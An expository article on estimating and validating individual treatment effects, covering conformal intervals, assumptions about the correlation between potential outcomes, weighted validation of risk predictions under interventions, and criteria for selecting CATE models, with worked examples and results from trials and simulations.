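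Braun and colleagues then tried the test on ACTG 175, a trial that randomly assigned adults with HIV to different drugs. They compared 532 people on zidovudine with 522 on zidovudine plus didanosine. The outcomes were CD4 and CD8 immune-cell counts after 20 weeks, and they sorted patients into nine groups by their counts before treatment. They tested three standard maps. Two preserve ranks in one count after the other, and the third moves outcomes as little as possible. All three passed, with p-values between 0.85 and 0.92. They also tested a deliberately wrong map, which fitted each arm as a whole but reversed part of the pairing. It failed, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

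The test can therefore expose a badly wrong pairing in real trial data, which comparing the two arms alone cannot do. But it could not distinguish among the three standard maps. They mostly agree, with a median difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two of them, and all three predict that adding didanosine raises almost every patient's CD4 count and leaves CD8 about the same. For patients with high CD4 and low CD8, one map predicts that CD8 would fall and another that it would rise, but the trial had few such patients to show which is right.

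The test also relies on strong assumptions. It cannot distinguish a wrong map from a baseline count that affects the outcome directly. More importantly, Braun and colleagues assume that a patient's outcome on one drug completely determines the outcome on the other, with no separate role for chance. This assumption rules out the independent pairing in the table above.

### Conformal intervals for one person's effect

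A model can give a range that is likely to contain the person's effect, rather than a single number. Conformal prediction is the most popular way to build such ranges. To predict blood pressure under treatment, for example, an analyst trains a model on half of the treated patients and measures its errors on the other half. If 90% of the errors are below 12 points, the interval for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus 12. With a small correction for sample size, this interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the patients in the second half. This holds for any model, though a bad model's intervals will be wide.

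Lei and Candès applied conformal inference to individual treatment effects in 2021, and were the first to do so according to *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025). Treated patients may differ from everyone else, so they weighted each patient's error using the propensity score. If doctors treat 90% of group A and 10% of group B, an error on a treated patient in group B must count nine times as much as one on a treated patient in group A to represent the whole population. In a completely randomised trial, everyone has the same weight.

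For a person in the study, one outcome has been observed, so only the other needs an interval. If a treated patient had a blood pressure of 130 at the end of the study and the interval for her untreated blood pressure is 135 to 160, the interval for the treatment's effect on her is −30 to −5, with the same guarantee as the interval for the missing outcome.

For a new person, both outcomes are missing. The simplest method builds a 95% interval for each outcome, then combines them into an interval for the effect. The lowest possible effect is the bottom of the treated interval minus the top of the untreated one, and the highest is the top of the treated interval minus the bottom of the untreated one. Each interval misses its outcome at most 5% of the time, so both are right at least 90% of the time, and whenever both are right the combined interval contains the effect. As *DR-Learners for Generalizing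 CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) points out, this holds however a person's two outcomes are related. But the combined interval is wide. If each outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it is the average effect plus or minus 3.92, which is wider than 90% coverage requires even if the two outcomes are perfectly opposed.

Lei and Candès therefore proposed a nested method. They compute effect intervals for the people in one part of the study, for whom one of the two potential outcomes is known, and train a second model to predict the ends of those intervals from people's characteristics. One version adds another conformal step, which keeps the guarantee. Another, which they call inexact, skips that step. According to the systematic review, the inexact intervals in their experiments were much narrower and often had about the same coverage.

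*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) shows how the inexact version can go wrong. Suppose the two outcomes are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the characteristics predict neither. For a person in the study, one outcome is known and the effect varies only with the other, so the right 90% interval extends 1.64 either side of its centre. The second model learns this width and applies it to new people. But for new people both outcomes are uncertain, so the effect has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the interval covers it only 75.5% of the time, however much data the model has.

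Tao and colleagues also prove a more general result about ordinary records, assuming only exchangeability and overlap, so that the propensity score is unknown. Any method that guarantees coverage in every possible population under these assumptions must produce intervals that are infinitely long on average. To see why, suppose we fill in everyone's missing outcome so that each person's effect is exactly 1,000, which is possible for any dataset. The filled-in population would violate exchangeability. But if the records contain a finely graded characteristic such as exact age, hardly any two people match, and no one could detect the violation from a finite dataset. Some population that does satisfy exchangeability would produce nearly indistinguishable data. A method with a 90% guarantee therefore has to include 1,000 in its interval at least 90% of the time, and the same is true of every other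 number.

The theorem does not apply to trials, where the propensity score is known, so the subtraction method keeps its guarantee there. For hospital records, a finite interval's coverage always depends on some further assumption, such as an accurate estimate of the propensity score. Tao and colleagues offer their own method, which is valid in large samples but assumes that the two outcomes are independent among similar people and that the errors are unrelated to people's characteristics.

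Even a valid coverage guarantee holds only on average over everyone. In simulations by Delbianco and Tohmé (2026, *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*), a standard method with a 90% target produced intervals that contained the true effect for 94.5% of people overall, but for only 62.3% in the region of characteristics where it did worst. The overall figure would badly mislead a patient in that region. Their own method gives more weight to calibration errors from people similar to the patient. It raised coverage in the worst region to 98%, compared with 58–87% for methods calibrated on everyone, but about one in twenty of its intervals was infinite because too few similar people were available.

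### Why nobody can count the coverage

In a trial, researchers can check how often intervals for one outcome, such as Y(1), are right by counting how many treated patients' outcomes fall inside them. They cannot check intervals for the effect this way. In the example with U, an interval containing only the value 0 covers every person's effect in the no-effect model and practically nobody's in the reversal model, but both models produce the same trial data.

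Whenever a paper reports that its intervals covered 90% or 62% of individual effects, those effects came from a simulation or were approximated from paired outcomes. In a simulation, the researchers choose how each person's two outcomes are related, and the coverage depends on that choice.

That dependence is easy to calculate. Let r be the correlation between Y(1) and Y(0) among people with the same characteristics. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the effect has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r). The table assumes that the two outcomes are jointly normal. Its last column shows how an interval of ±1.64 around the average effect, which is correct when r is 0.5, performs at other values of r.

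| r | Standard deviation of the effect | 90% of effects lie within this distance of the average | People worse off if the average effect is +0.5 | Effects that ±1.64 covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.64 | 31% | 90% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 36% | 75.5% |
| −1 | 2 | 3.29 | 40% | 58.9% |

Every row is consistent with the same trial data. If r = 1, everyone's effect would equal the CATE of +0.5, and if r = −1, the treatment would leave 40% of people worse off. The Makarov bounds for this case allowed that share to be as high as 80%, because they don't assume that the two potential outcomes are jointly normal.

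### Choosing a correlation

Bodik, Huang and Yu, in the paper with the 30 crossover datasets, propose stating an assumed correlation r and building the interval from it. They start with an interval for each outcome. If a and b are the distances from the predicted values to the relevant ends of those intervals, the interval for the effect extends √(a² + b² − 2rab) from the estimated CATE. This distance is a + b when r = −1 and shrinks as r rises. They prove that the interval reaches its target coverage when the true correlation is at least as high as the assumed one, provided that the outcomes follow bell curves, the CATE estimate is not too far off, and coverage is not much worse for people whose outcomes vary most. Assuming a low r is therefore safer when the true correlation is uncertain.

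They compared the method with four others on simulated datasets of 2,000 people, in which they set the true r. Except for the subtraction method, the competing methods covered too few people when r was −0.5 or lower and too many when it was 0.5 or higher. With the correct r, the new intervals covered close to 90% of people at every value of r tested, and at r = 1 they were a third to half as long as the others. Assuming an r that was 0.25 too low made them about 10–20% wider.

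With 15 characteristics and a high r, the basic version covered too few people. A high r makes the interval so narrow that errors in the estimated CATE matter, and those errors grow with the number of characteristics. Adding part of the CATE's own confidence interval fixed this and made the intervals 1–8% wider. The simulations show that the method works when r is correct or too low, but they could not show whether anyone can supply such an r for a real treatment.

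Extra measurements can reveal part of the correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment. Suppose a hospital has laboratory results for some patients beyond the routine characteristics that the model uses. Each arm's data show how these results relate to the outcome in that arm. If patients with bad results tend to do badly in both arms, the data show that part of the correlation, but the rest stays unknown. Bodik and colleagues tried this on a dataset of twins, where one twin's outcome can stand in for the other's counterfactual. The correlation within pairs was about 0.6. Using only one outcome per pair, they could show that the correlation was at least about 0.4 if the unknown part is not negative. Without that assumption, the lower limit dropped to about −0.1.

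They regard a positive r as a natural starting point where stable traits such as general health affect both outcomes in the same way. That is reasonable for blood pressure but not for the two-group trial, where the patients who do well without the drug are mostly in the group that it harms. Once the records include group membership, the share of all patients who would recover either way must lie between 20% and 30%. The correlation between the two outcomes across all patients is then between −0.41 and 0, so a model that ignored the groups and assumed a positive r would be wrong.

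The same r determines how much a person's observed outcome reveals about the missing one. Bodik predicts the missing outcome by taking the average outcome under the other action and adding r times the person's deviation from average, rescaled for the difference in spread. For the untreated patient who scored 60, one standard deviation above the untreated average, the predicted treated score is 60 + 20r, which is 60 at r = 0, 70 at r = 0.5 and 80 at r = 1. The formula again assumes that outcomes follow bell curves. Bodik shows that in general even a correct r is not enough, because a single answer requires knowing the full relation between the two outcomes.

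The interval around that prediction narrows slowly as r rises, because its width is proportional to √(1 − r²). At r = 0, the 90% interval for the patient's treated score runs from 27 to 93. At r = 0.74, the average correlation in the crossover datasets, it runs from about 53 to 97, which is about a third narrower. For the interval to be half as wide as at r = 0, r would have to be 0.87.

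## How can a predicted outcome under one chosen action be checked?

An analyst can check a prediction about one action, such as a patient's risk of dying if untreated, against the records of people who went untreated. Outside a randomised trial, these people seldom represent all patients, so the analyst has to reweight them to match the full patient group.

### Making the untreated stand for everyone

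Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, half of them mildly and half severely. Without treatment, 10% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe cases would die. Doctors treat 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

| | People | Untreated | Deaths among the untreated | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Severe | 500 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
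| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | | 300 |

If nobody received treatment, 300 of the 1,000 would die, so a model that does not use severity and predicts a 30% risk for everyone is right on average. But only 90 of the 500 untreated patients (18%) died, so the model seems to overstate the risk badly. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) calls this check the subset approach, because it uses only the people who happened to follow the action in question.

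Inverse probability weighting corrects the figure by counting each untreated person as 1 divided by the chance that someone like them goes untreated. An untreated mild case counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people, and an untreated severe case counts as 1/0.2, or 5 people. The weighted deaths add up to 300 in 1,000, which is the 30% that the model predicted.

The subset approach can also give the wrong model the better score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. Among the untreated patients, a model that predicts 18% for everyone scores 0.148, and the model that predicts 30% scores 0.162. With the weights, the scores are 0.224 and 0.210, so the 30% model scores better.

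The validation data must include severity even if the model doesn't use it, because the weights depend on it. If the model uses severity and predicts 50% for severe cases and 10% for the others, its predictions are right in both groups even without weights. But its unweighted Brier score would be misleadingly low, at 0.122 instead of 0.170, because the untreated include few of the severe cases, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict.

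Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Here the 500 untreated patients give an estimate about as precise as 320 equally weighted patients would, and more extreme weights would lower the precision further.

### When ordinary validation prefers the harmful model

Most validation studies compare predictions with observed outcomes, whether or not people received treatment. Van Egeraat, Keogh and van Geloven simulate 10,000 patients in *ipeval*, a software package for weighted validation, to show what can go wrong. In the simulation, treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome, but doctors mostly give it to high-risk patients. One model doesn't account for this, so it estimates that treatment raises the risk. Another corrects for it when estimating the effect of treatment.

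On the recorded outcomes, the model that gets the effect backwards scores better than the corrected model. Its Brier score is lower (0.197 against 0.208) and its AUC is higher (0.764 against 0.739). The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to someone who had the outcome than to someone who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The backward model predicts well because, under the doctors' current habits, treated patients tend to be at high risk.

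Weighted validation reverses the ranking of the two models. If nobody received treatment, there would be 25% more bad outcomes than the backward model predicts and 1% more than the corrected model predicts. If everyone received it, there would be 19% fewer than the backward model predicts and 3% fewer than the corrected model predicts. Anyone who followed the backward model would withhold a helpful treatment from every patient.

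The weighted AUC does not detect the problem. Both models score 0.755 for outcomes without treatment and 0.760 with it. The scores match because, once the action is the same for everyone, both models rank patients in the same order by the same single characteristic. Only the calibration and the Brier score show that the predicted risks are wrong.

### Modelling the outcome instead of the treatment

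Weighting requires a model of how doctors choose treatments. Boyer and colleagues describe an alternative that requires a model of outcomes instead. In the example with mild and severe cases, the analyst would estimate the average squared error of the 30% prediction separately for untreated mild cases (0.13) and untreated severe cases (0.29). Half of all patients are mild cases and half are severe, so the score for everyone is the average of the two, 0.21, the same as the weighted result.

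A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. It starts with the squared error the outcome model predicts for each person, then adds the weighted average of actual minus predicted squared error among the untreated. Suppose the outcome model omits severity and predicts 0.162 for everyone. That is 0.032 too high for mild cases and 0.128 too low for severe ones. After weighting, the two groups count equally, so the correction is +0.048 and the total is again 0.21. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is still 0.21. In large samples, the doubly robust estimate is therefore correct if either the outcome model or the weights are correct.

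In 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 people in the training set and 500 in the test set, Boyer and colleagues measured how well a model predicted outcomes without treatment. The true AUC was 0.784, and ordinary validation gave 0.742.

| | Outcome model | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both supporting models correct | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| Treatment model wrong | 0.783 | 0.762 | 0.782 |
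| Outcome model wrong | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.783 |

Weighting generally gave the least precise estimates and outcome modelling the most precise.

With real data, nobody knows which supporting model is wrong. Boyer and colleagues also evaluated two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, one that aimed to predict risk without statins and one that ignored statin use. They used about 4,100 participants in an American heart study, half of them for testing. On recorded outcomes, the model that ignored statins had a slightly better Brier score, 0.069 against 0.072. For a population without statins, the model of risk without statins scored better under all three methods, but its estimated score was 0.085 from outcome modelling, 0.087 from the doubly robust method and 0.099 from weighting. These estimates would agree in a large enough sample if the supporting models were right, so Boyer and colleagues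 suspect that at least one was wrong. Disagreement between the methods is a useful warning sign, although agreement would not prove that the records contain everything that influenced treatment.

### Treatment plans that last for years

Many predictions concern a plan rather than a single decision, such as the five-year risk of dying if a patient never starts a drug. The subset approach fails here even if doctors choose at random. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of dying in any year without the drug. In the first year, 100 die. Half of the 900 survivors, chosen at random, then start the drug, and 45 of the 450 who don't start it die in the second year. Among the 550 people who never started the drug, 145 have died, or 26%, but the true two-year risk without it is 19%.

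The true two-year risk without the drug is 19%. The subset approach keeps only the 550 people who never took the drug, of whom 100 died in the first year and 450 survived it and stayed off the drug. In this subset, 145 people died, or 26%. The people who died in the first year had no chance to start the drug, so they all stay in the subset, while half of the survivors are excluded because they started it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

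Keogh and van Geloven's procedure avoids the bias by using each person's follow-up only while they follow the plan. It needs a validation dataset with repeated visits that record treatment, the outcome and the health measurements that influence treatment. The analyst first uses the model to predict the risk under the plan for everyone, including people who never followed it.

The next step is artificial censoring. If the plan is never to take the drug, the analyst stops following a person at the visit where they start it. People who start at the first visit contribute no follow-up. If the plan is always to take the drug, the analyst stops following people when they go without it.

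The analyst then weights each remaining person by the inverse of the probability of having kept to the plan so far. A patient whose chance of staying off the drug was 80% at one visit and 50% at the next then has a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5), or 2.5. The probability at each visit depends on the patient's latest measurements and earlier history. The analyst has to estimate these probabilities from the validation data, because doctors there may prescribe differently from those in the training data. In the two-year example, early deaths have a weight of 1 and later deaths a weight of 2, so there are 100 + 90 weighted deaths, which gives the correct 19%.

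With these weights, the analyst can compute three kinds of score.

- Calibration compares the predicted risk with the weighted proportion of people who have the event by a given time. The observed/expected ratio is the overall proportion divided by the average prediction, so 1 is ideal. Repeating the comparison in ten groups, from lowest to highest predicted risk, shows whether the model is wrong for people at particular levels of risk.
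- The c-index is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who had the event sooner. A pair counts only if the other person was still under observation and on the plan when that event happened, and its weight is the product of the two people's weights.
- The Brier score weights each person who had the event by their weight at that moment, and each person who did not by their weight at the end of the period. The scaled version measures the improvement over a model that gives everyone the average risk. It is 0% if there is no improvement and negative if the model is worse.

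People also leave a study for ordinary reasons, such as the study ending, and the c-index and Brier score need another weight to account for this. The procedure assumes consistency, exchangeability and overlap, the last two at every visit, and a correct model for the weights.

### How well the procedure works in simulations

Keogh and van Geloven simulated 1,000 validation datasets of 3,000 people with five visits each. Because the data were simulated, they could also generate the outcomes the same people would have had if everyone had followed the treatment plan, and score the model against those outcomes. These are the average results for the plan of never taking the treatment.

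| | True score | Weighted | Subset approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model: observed/expected | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.145 |
| Correct model: c-index | 0.546 | 0.547 | 0.578 |
| Correct model: scaled Brier score | 1.2% | 1.2% | −3.0% |
| Model with risks too high: observed/expected | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.973 |
| Model with risks too high: scaled Brier score | −5.4% | −5.4% | 1.9% |

The subset approach made the correct model look worse than useless and the bad model look almost well calibrated. The approach did much better for the plan of always taking the treatment, because people in the simulation who started treatment never stopped. The subset therefore depended only on the first visit, before anyone could have died.

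They then broke the assumptions on purpose. When the weights ignored the health measurement that influenced treatment, the observed/expected ratio was 0.03 too low. In a second set of simulations, where the treatment and the measurement both had stronger effects, it was 0.15 too low. Using only the measurement from the first visit, an easy mistake with sparse records, made the ratio 0.11 too low in that second set. When only about 31 of the 3,000 people remained untreated after the last visit, the scaled Brier score was too high by 3.4 percentage points, almost three times its true value.

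Even with these violations, weighting was less biased than the subset approach in 110 of 128 comparisons. That is a reason to prefer weighting, but an error of 0.15 in the observed/expected ratio could still lead someone to reject a good model.

### Liver transplants

Keogh and van Geloven also applied the procedure to 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. They built one model for patients who receive a transplant now and another for patients who never receive one. Both predict the three-year risk of dying or of leaving the list because of worsening health. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one.

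| | Without a transplant | With a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.983 | 1.060 |
| c-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |
| Scaled Brier score | 66.8% | 12.0% |

The average predictions were close to the weighted outcomes. The model for patients without a transplant was also fairly good at identifying who would do worst, but the model for transplanted patients was only slightly better than guessing. These scores suggest that the predictions are much better at identifying who is in most danger without an organ than who will do well with one.

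The scaled Brier scores look too high, however. If predictions are well calibrated, the scaled Brier score cannot exceed 2 × AUC − 1. The weighted AUCs at three years were 0.781 and 0.552, so the limits are 56% and 10%, and both reported scores exceed them. Unstable weights could explain this, because only 7,146 of the 49,966 validation records began with a transplant, and these had to represent all the others.

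Keogh and van Geloven randomly divided records, not patients, between the data for building the models and the data for testing them. A patient could have several records with different starting dates, so at least 18,000 patients appear in both sets, which may make the scores a little too good.

### Is the check circular?

Some models take the effect of a treatment from published trials rather than estimating it from their data. Suppose such a model assumes that a blood-pressure drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter. To check its predictions of risk without the drug, the analyst needs to estimate what would have happened to people who took the drug if they hadn't taken it. One way is to adjust their recorded outcomes to undo the assumed one-quarter reduction. If the drug actually does nothing for these patients, the adjusted outcomes and the predictions are wrong by the same proportion,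 so the check doesn't detect the error.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, a 2026 study of 4 million people in the UK, uses this kind of adjustment and acknowledges the problem. Its main results test whether the predicted risks are accurate, assuming the imported effects are correct. Its best-calibrated models were off by an average of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers built the validation outcomes with effects that differed from those in the models, the scores for the whole cohort hardly changed. This is weak reassurance, because only about 7% of the cohort took blood-pressure drugs at the start and 3% took statins, so even a badly wrong effect would make little difference to the overall score.

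The researchers also tried Keogh and van Geloven's weighting, which does not use the imported effects. It suggested that one of the models was miscalibrated. But a few people had enormous weights, so the 4 million records gave only as much information as a far smaller sample. Weights grow quickly over a ten-year plan. Someone who stays off a drug for ten years has a weight of about 9 if the chance of doing so was 80% each year, and 1,024 if it was 50%. When the researchers used the same assumptions to estimate the drugs' effects, the estimates were in the wrong direction, probably because the records lacked some of the reasons for treatment. They concluded that their data did not support the assumptions behind the weighting. This check was therefore unreliable and their other check was circular, so neither establishes how accurate the predictions are.

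That last test is worth copying when trials have already shown a drug's average effect, because an analyst can then check whether the weights reproduce that effect before using them to score a model.

Simulating the missing outcomes has a similar weakness. Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, studied 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months. They modelled how the cancer progressed and used the models to simulate about 7,000 men who did not have the operation. A standard prediction model, which ignored surgery, had an AUC of 0.83 in the simulated cohort (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.85). In the real cohort, where only 48 men developed metastases, the interval was 0.75 to 0.89. The simulated interval is narrower because it was calculated as if the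 simulation were exactly right. Zugna and colleagues state that their analysis is not an external validation, since the simulated men come from the same data as the prediction model.

Evaluating predictions under treatment plans closer to usual practice can reduce the dependence on extreme weights. Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluating only plans that enough people follow. ipeval's *Evaluating predictions under longitudinal interventions* shows how to specify treatment at the first two visits and leave the rest to the doctors. Kim (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, predicts outcomes if doctors gave a treatment less often, rather than never. In the example with 1,000 patients, cutting the odds of treatment to a tenth would lower the share of severe cases treated from 80% to 29% and the largest weight from 5 to about 3.6. This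 approach works even if some patients always receive the treatment. But it tests predictions for a change in policy, so it doesn't check a patient's predicted risk without the drug.

### Why two good predictions can give a bad difference

A model that predicts well under each action may still be wrong about the difference between them. Suppose that, in the same example, 15% of mild cases and 25% of severe cases would die with treatment, and that a model uses severity to predict the risk with treatment but not the risk without it.

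| | Predicted risk untreated | True risk untreated | Predicted risk treated | True risk treated | Predicted benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 15 points | −5 points |
| Severe | 30% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 5 points | 25 points |

Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated. Of the people with a predicted risk of 30% without treatment, 30% would die without it, and the predicted risk with treatment exactly matches the death rate under treatment in each group. But the model recommends treatment most strongly for people with mild cases, whom the treatment harms.

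The model also gets the average benefit right, at 10 points. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), a proposal for testing simulated patients, treats accuracy on recorded outcomes and agreement with a randomised trial's average effect as separate levels of validation. This model would be calibrated on the trial's recorded outcomes and match its average effect, and would fail only when the analyst compared effects separately for mild and severe cases, which the framework also recommends. Analysts can also score the predicted differences using pseudo-outcomes, which are numbers computed from the data that average out to the CATE.

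A model that predicted both outcomes from severity would get every number in the table right, but the 25-point benefit it predicted for severe cases would be an average over those patients. Calibration, the c-index and the Brier score cannot show which severe patients the treatment saves or whether it kills any, because each uses outcomes under only one action.

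## How can predicted treatment effects be scored when nobody's effect is known?

Analysts can score a model's predicted effects against pseudo-outcomes. A pseudo-outcome is a number computed from one person's record so that its average among people with the same characteristics equals their CATE. It is useless as an estimate of that person's own effect, but the errors cancel out over many people, so a large validation set can show which of two models is closer to the true CATEs. Other scores measure only whether a model ranks people correctly by effect or recommends the right treatment.

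### Squared error against a pseudo-outcome

In the two-group trial, an evaluator can assign +2 to each treated person who recovers, −2 to each untreated person who recovers, and 0 to everyone else. Each recovery counts double because each arm contains only half of each group.

| | Treated and recovered (+2) | Untreated and recovered (−2) | Everyone else (0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35% | 5% | 60% | +0.6 |
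| Group B | 25% | 45% | 30% | −0.4 |

The averages are the two CATEs. A model's score is the average squared difference between these values and its predictions. If P is the pseudo-outcome, f the predicted effect and τ the true CATE, then

average of (P − f)² = average of (P − τ)² + average of (τ − f)².

Expanding the square also produces the term 2(P − τ)(τ − f), but it averages to zero because people with the same characteristics share the same τ − f and their values of P average τ. The average of (τ − f)² is the model's error in predicting the CATE. The average of (P − τ)² is noise that is the same for every model.

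The noise here is 1.24 in group A, 2.64 in group B, and 1.94 overall. A model that predicts +0.6 for group A and −0.4 for group B therefore scores 1.94, while a model that predicts +0.1 for everyone scores 2.19. The difference of 0.25 is the second model's true squared error, since its predictions are off by 0.5 in both groups.

With real data, a score of 2.19 alone can't show whether a model is good, because nobody knows how much of it is noise. Only the gap between the two models' scores is informative. Noise also makes small gaps hard to detect. About 120 people are enough for the expected gap of 0.25 to equal its 95% margin of error. If the two models' predictions differed by 0.05 in each group instead of 0.5, the expected gap would equal its margin of error only with about 12,000 people.

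### The doubly robust pseudo-outcome

Much of the noise comes from differences in outcome that an analyst could have predicted. The doubly robust pseudo-outcome starts from a predicted effect and adds a correction for how far the person's outcome was from its prediction:

m1(x) − m0(x) + (W / e(x)) × (Y − m1(x)) − ((1 − W) / (1 − e(x))) × (Y − m0(x)).

Here m1(x) and m0(x) are the estimated average outcomes with and without treatment for people with characteristics x, e(x) is the propensity score, and W is 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people. In group A, a treated person who recovers has a score of 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2, and one who does not has a score of 0.6 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.8. The group averages are still +0.6 and −0.4, but the noise falls from 1.94 to 0.64, so the same comparison needs about 40 people instead of 120.

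The name refers to a second advantage, which doubly robust estimates also have for predictions under one action. In the earlier example, doctors gave the drug to 90% of group A and 10% of group B. If an analyst wrongly uses a propensity score of 0.5 for everyone, the simple pseudo-outcomes average +1.24 in group A and −1.52 in group B, both far too extreme. The doubly robust ones still average the true effects, +0.6 and −0.4, if m1 and m0 are right. If the analyst also estimates m1 and m0 without regard to group, the averages become +0.04 and −0.32, and the best score would go to a model that predicts almost no benefit for group A.

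### The R-loss

Nie and Wager devised the R-loss for fitting models, and Schuler and colleagues proposed using it to choose between models that had already been fitted. It is the average of

[(Y − m(x)) − (W − e(x)) × f(x)]²,

where m(x) is the average outcome of people with characteristics x whether or not they received treatment, which is 0.4 in group A and 0.7 in group B. If exchangeability holds, a person's outcome differs from m(x) by (W − e(x)) times the CATE, plus noise that averages zero. A model that predicts the CATE correctly therefore leaves only the noise.

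In a trial that treats half its participants, the R-loss is exactly a quarter of the doubly robust score when both use the correct averages. The two models above score 0.16 and 0.22 instead of 0.64 and 0.89, so their ranking is the same. The two criteria can rank models differently when the propensity score e(x) varies, because the R-loss multiplies each person's squared error by e(x)(1 − e(x)). That weight is 0.25 for someone with a 50% chance of treatment and about 0.02 for someone with a 98% chance.

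The doubly robust score counts both people equally, but it multiplies the prediction errors of untreated people in the 98% group by 50, so a handful of records can determine the result. The R-loss avoids this instability by giving very little weight to patients whom doctors nearly always treat. It can therefore give a good score to a model that is badly wrong about those patients, which matters if people will use the model to question what doctors nearly always do.

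### Bias towards models built like the scorer

The simplest way to score candidate models without the true CATE is to estimate it from the validation data with a new model and measure how far each candidate's predictions are from that estimate. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, call this a plug-in criterion and point out that it is circular, because the analyst must first choose a reference model.

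If the analyst's reference model ignores the groups and estimates an effect of +0.1 for everyone, the wrong candidate, which also predicts +0.1 for everyone, gets a perfect score of 0, while the candidate that predicts the true CATEs gets 0.25. The same problem can arise in less obvious ways. Some methods fit one outcome model to all patients with treatment as another input, which tends to shrink differences in effect towards zero. If the reference and a candidate both work this way, they shrink the same differences, so the candidate scores well despite this error.

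Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Validating Causal Inference Models via Influence Functions*, start with a plug-in estimate of a model's error and then correct it. An influence function measures how much an estimate would change if the data contained slightly more people of a given kind. They use it like the derivative in a Taylor expansion, to estimate how far the plug-in error is from the true one. The standard form of this correction adds, for each person,

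2 × (reference effect − candidate's predicted effect) × (weighted prediction error),

where the weighted prediction error is the last two terms of the doubly robust formula. In the example, the correction lowers the correct candidate's score from 0.25 to −0.25 and leaves the other's at 0. The correct candidate now wins by 0.25, which is the true gap. The estimated errors themselves are still 0.25 too low, and one is an impossible negative squared error, because the correction is only a first-order approximation.

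The doubly robust squared error expands to this corrected error plus the square of the weighted prediction error, and that square is the same for every candidate model. Influence-function validation in this form therefore ranks the candidates exactly as the doubly robust score does when both use the same estimates of m1, m0 and e.

Curth and van der Schaar found in simulations that plug-in criteria are likely to favour candidates that resemble the reference model, and that this bias is weaker for criteria that use pseudo-outcomes. Some bias remains because most pseudo-outcomes also contain estimated averages. The analyst whose propensity score and averages were both wrong, and whose pseudo-outcomes averaged +0.04 and −0.32, would still favour candidates with the same errors.

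A fourth option is to choose the model that best predicts recorded outcomes. This needs no reference model, but it cannot score a model that outputs only an effect, and a model that predicts outcomes well can still predict effects badly, as in the example with mild and severe cases. Curth and van der Schaar show with two models that the one with worse outcome predictions can predict effects better. If a model's predicted risk is 2 points too high with treatment and 2 points too low without it, its predicted effect is 4 points off. If another model's predicted risks are both 5 points too high, its outcome predictions are worse, but its predicted effect is exactly right.

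### Which criterion picks the best model?

Researchers have compared the criteria on simulated data, where the true CATE is known. The results depend heavily on the simulation.

Schuler and colleagues ran 16 simulations, each with 1,000 people for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Choosing models by the R-loss gave the lowest error in nine, counting one tie, and usually came close in the others. The large exception was a simulation with non-random treatment, in which the model chosen by the R-loss had an average squared error of 1.99, against 0.02 for the model that best predicted recorded outcomes.

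Alaa and van der Schaar tested ten methods on 77 datasets from a 2016 competition. The datasets combined the records of the same 4,802 children with different simulated treatments and outcomes. Their procedure picked the best method 72% of the time, compared with 65% for the plug-in criterion, 53% for prediction of recorded outcomes, and 84% for a check with access to both potential outcomes.

Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, with 34 criteria, 415 candidate models and 78 datasets. They also automatically tuned the outcome and propensity models that the criteria use, which earlier studies had done only over a small range of settings. The table shows how much the chosen model's squared error exceeded the best candidate's, averaged over 75 competition datasets.

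| Criterion | Choosing among all candidates | Choosing the best of each type first |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, separate outcome models for treated and untreated | 56% | 56% |
| Doubly robust, separate outcome models | 56% | 56% |
| Plug-in, one outcome model | 95% | 93% |
| R-loss | 400% | 388% |
| Ranking score (Qini) | 132% | 58% |
| Average outcome under the model's recommendations (doubly robust) | 1,302% | 64% |
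| Influence function | 145,575% | 326% |

The R-loss, which did best in Schuler and colleagues' simulations, was among the weaker criteria here. The doubly robust score did no better than the plug-in estimate. When Mahajan and colleagues built both from one outcome model instead of two, they did much worse, at 93% and 95%. On these datasets, the quality of the criterion's outcome models therefore mattered far more than the doubly robust correction. Some of the plug-in estimate's success may also come from the bias that Curth and van der Schaar describe, since many candidates used outcome models tuned in the same way.

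The influence-function result is odd, since the standard correction ranks models the same way the doubly robust score does. The failure must come from the particular formula or estimates used, not from influence-function correction itself.

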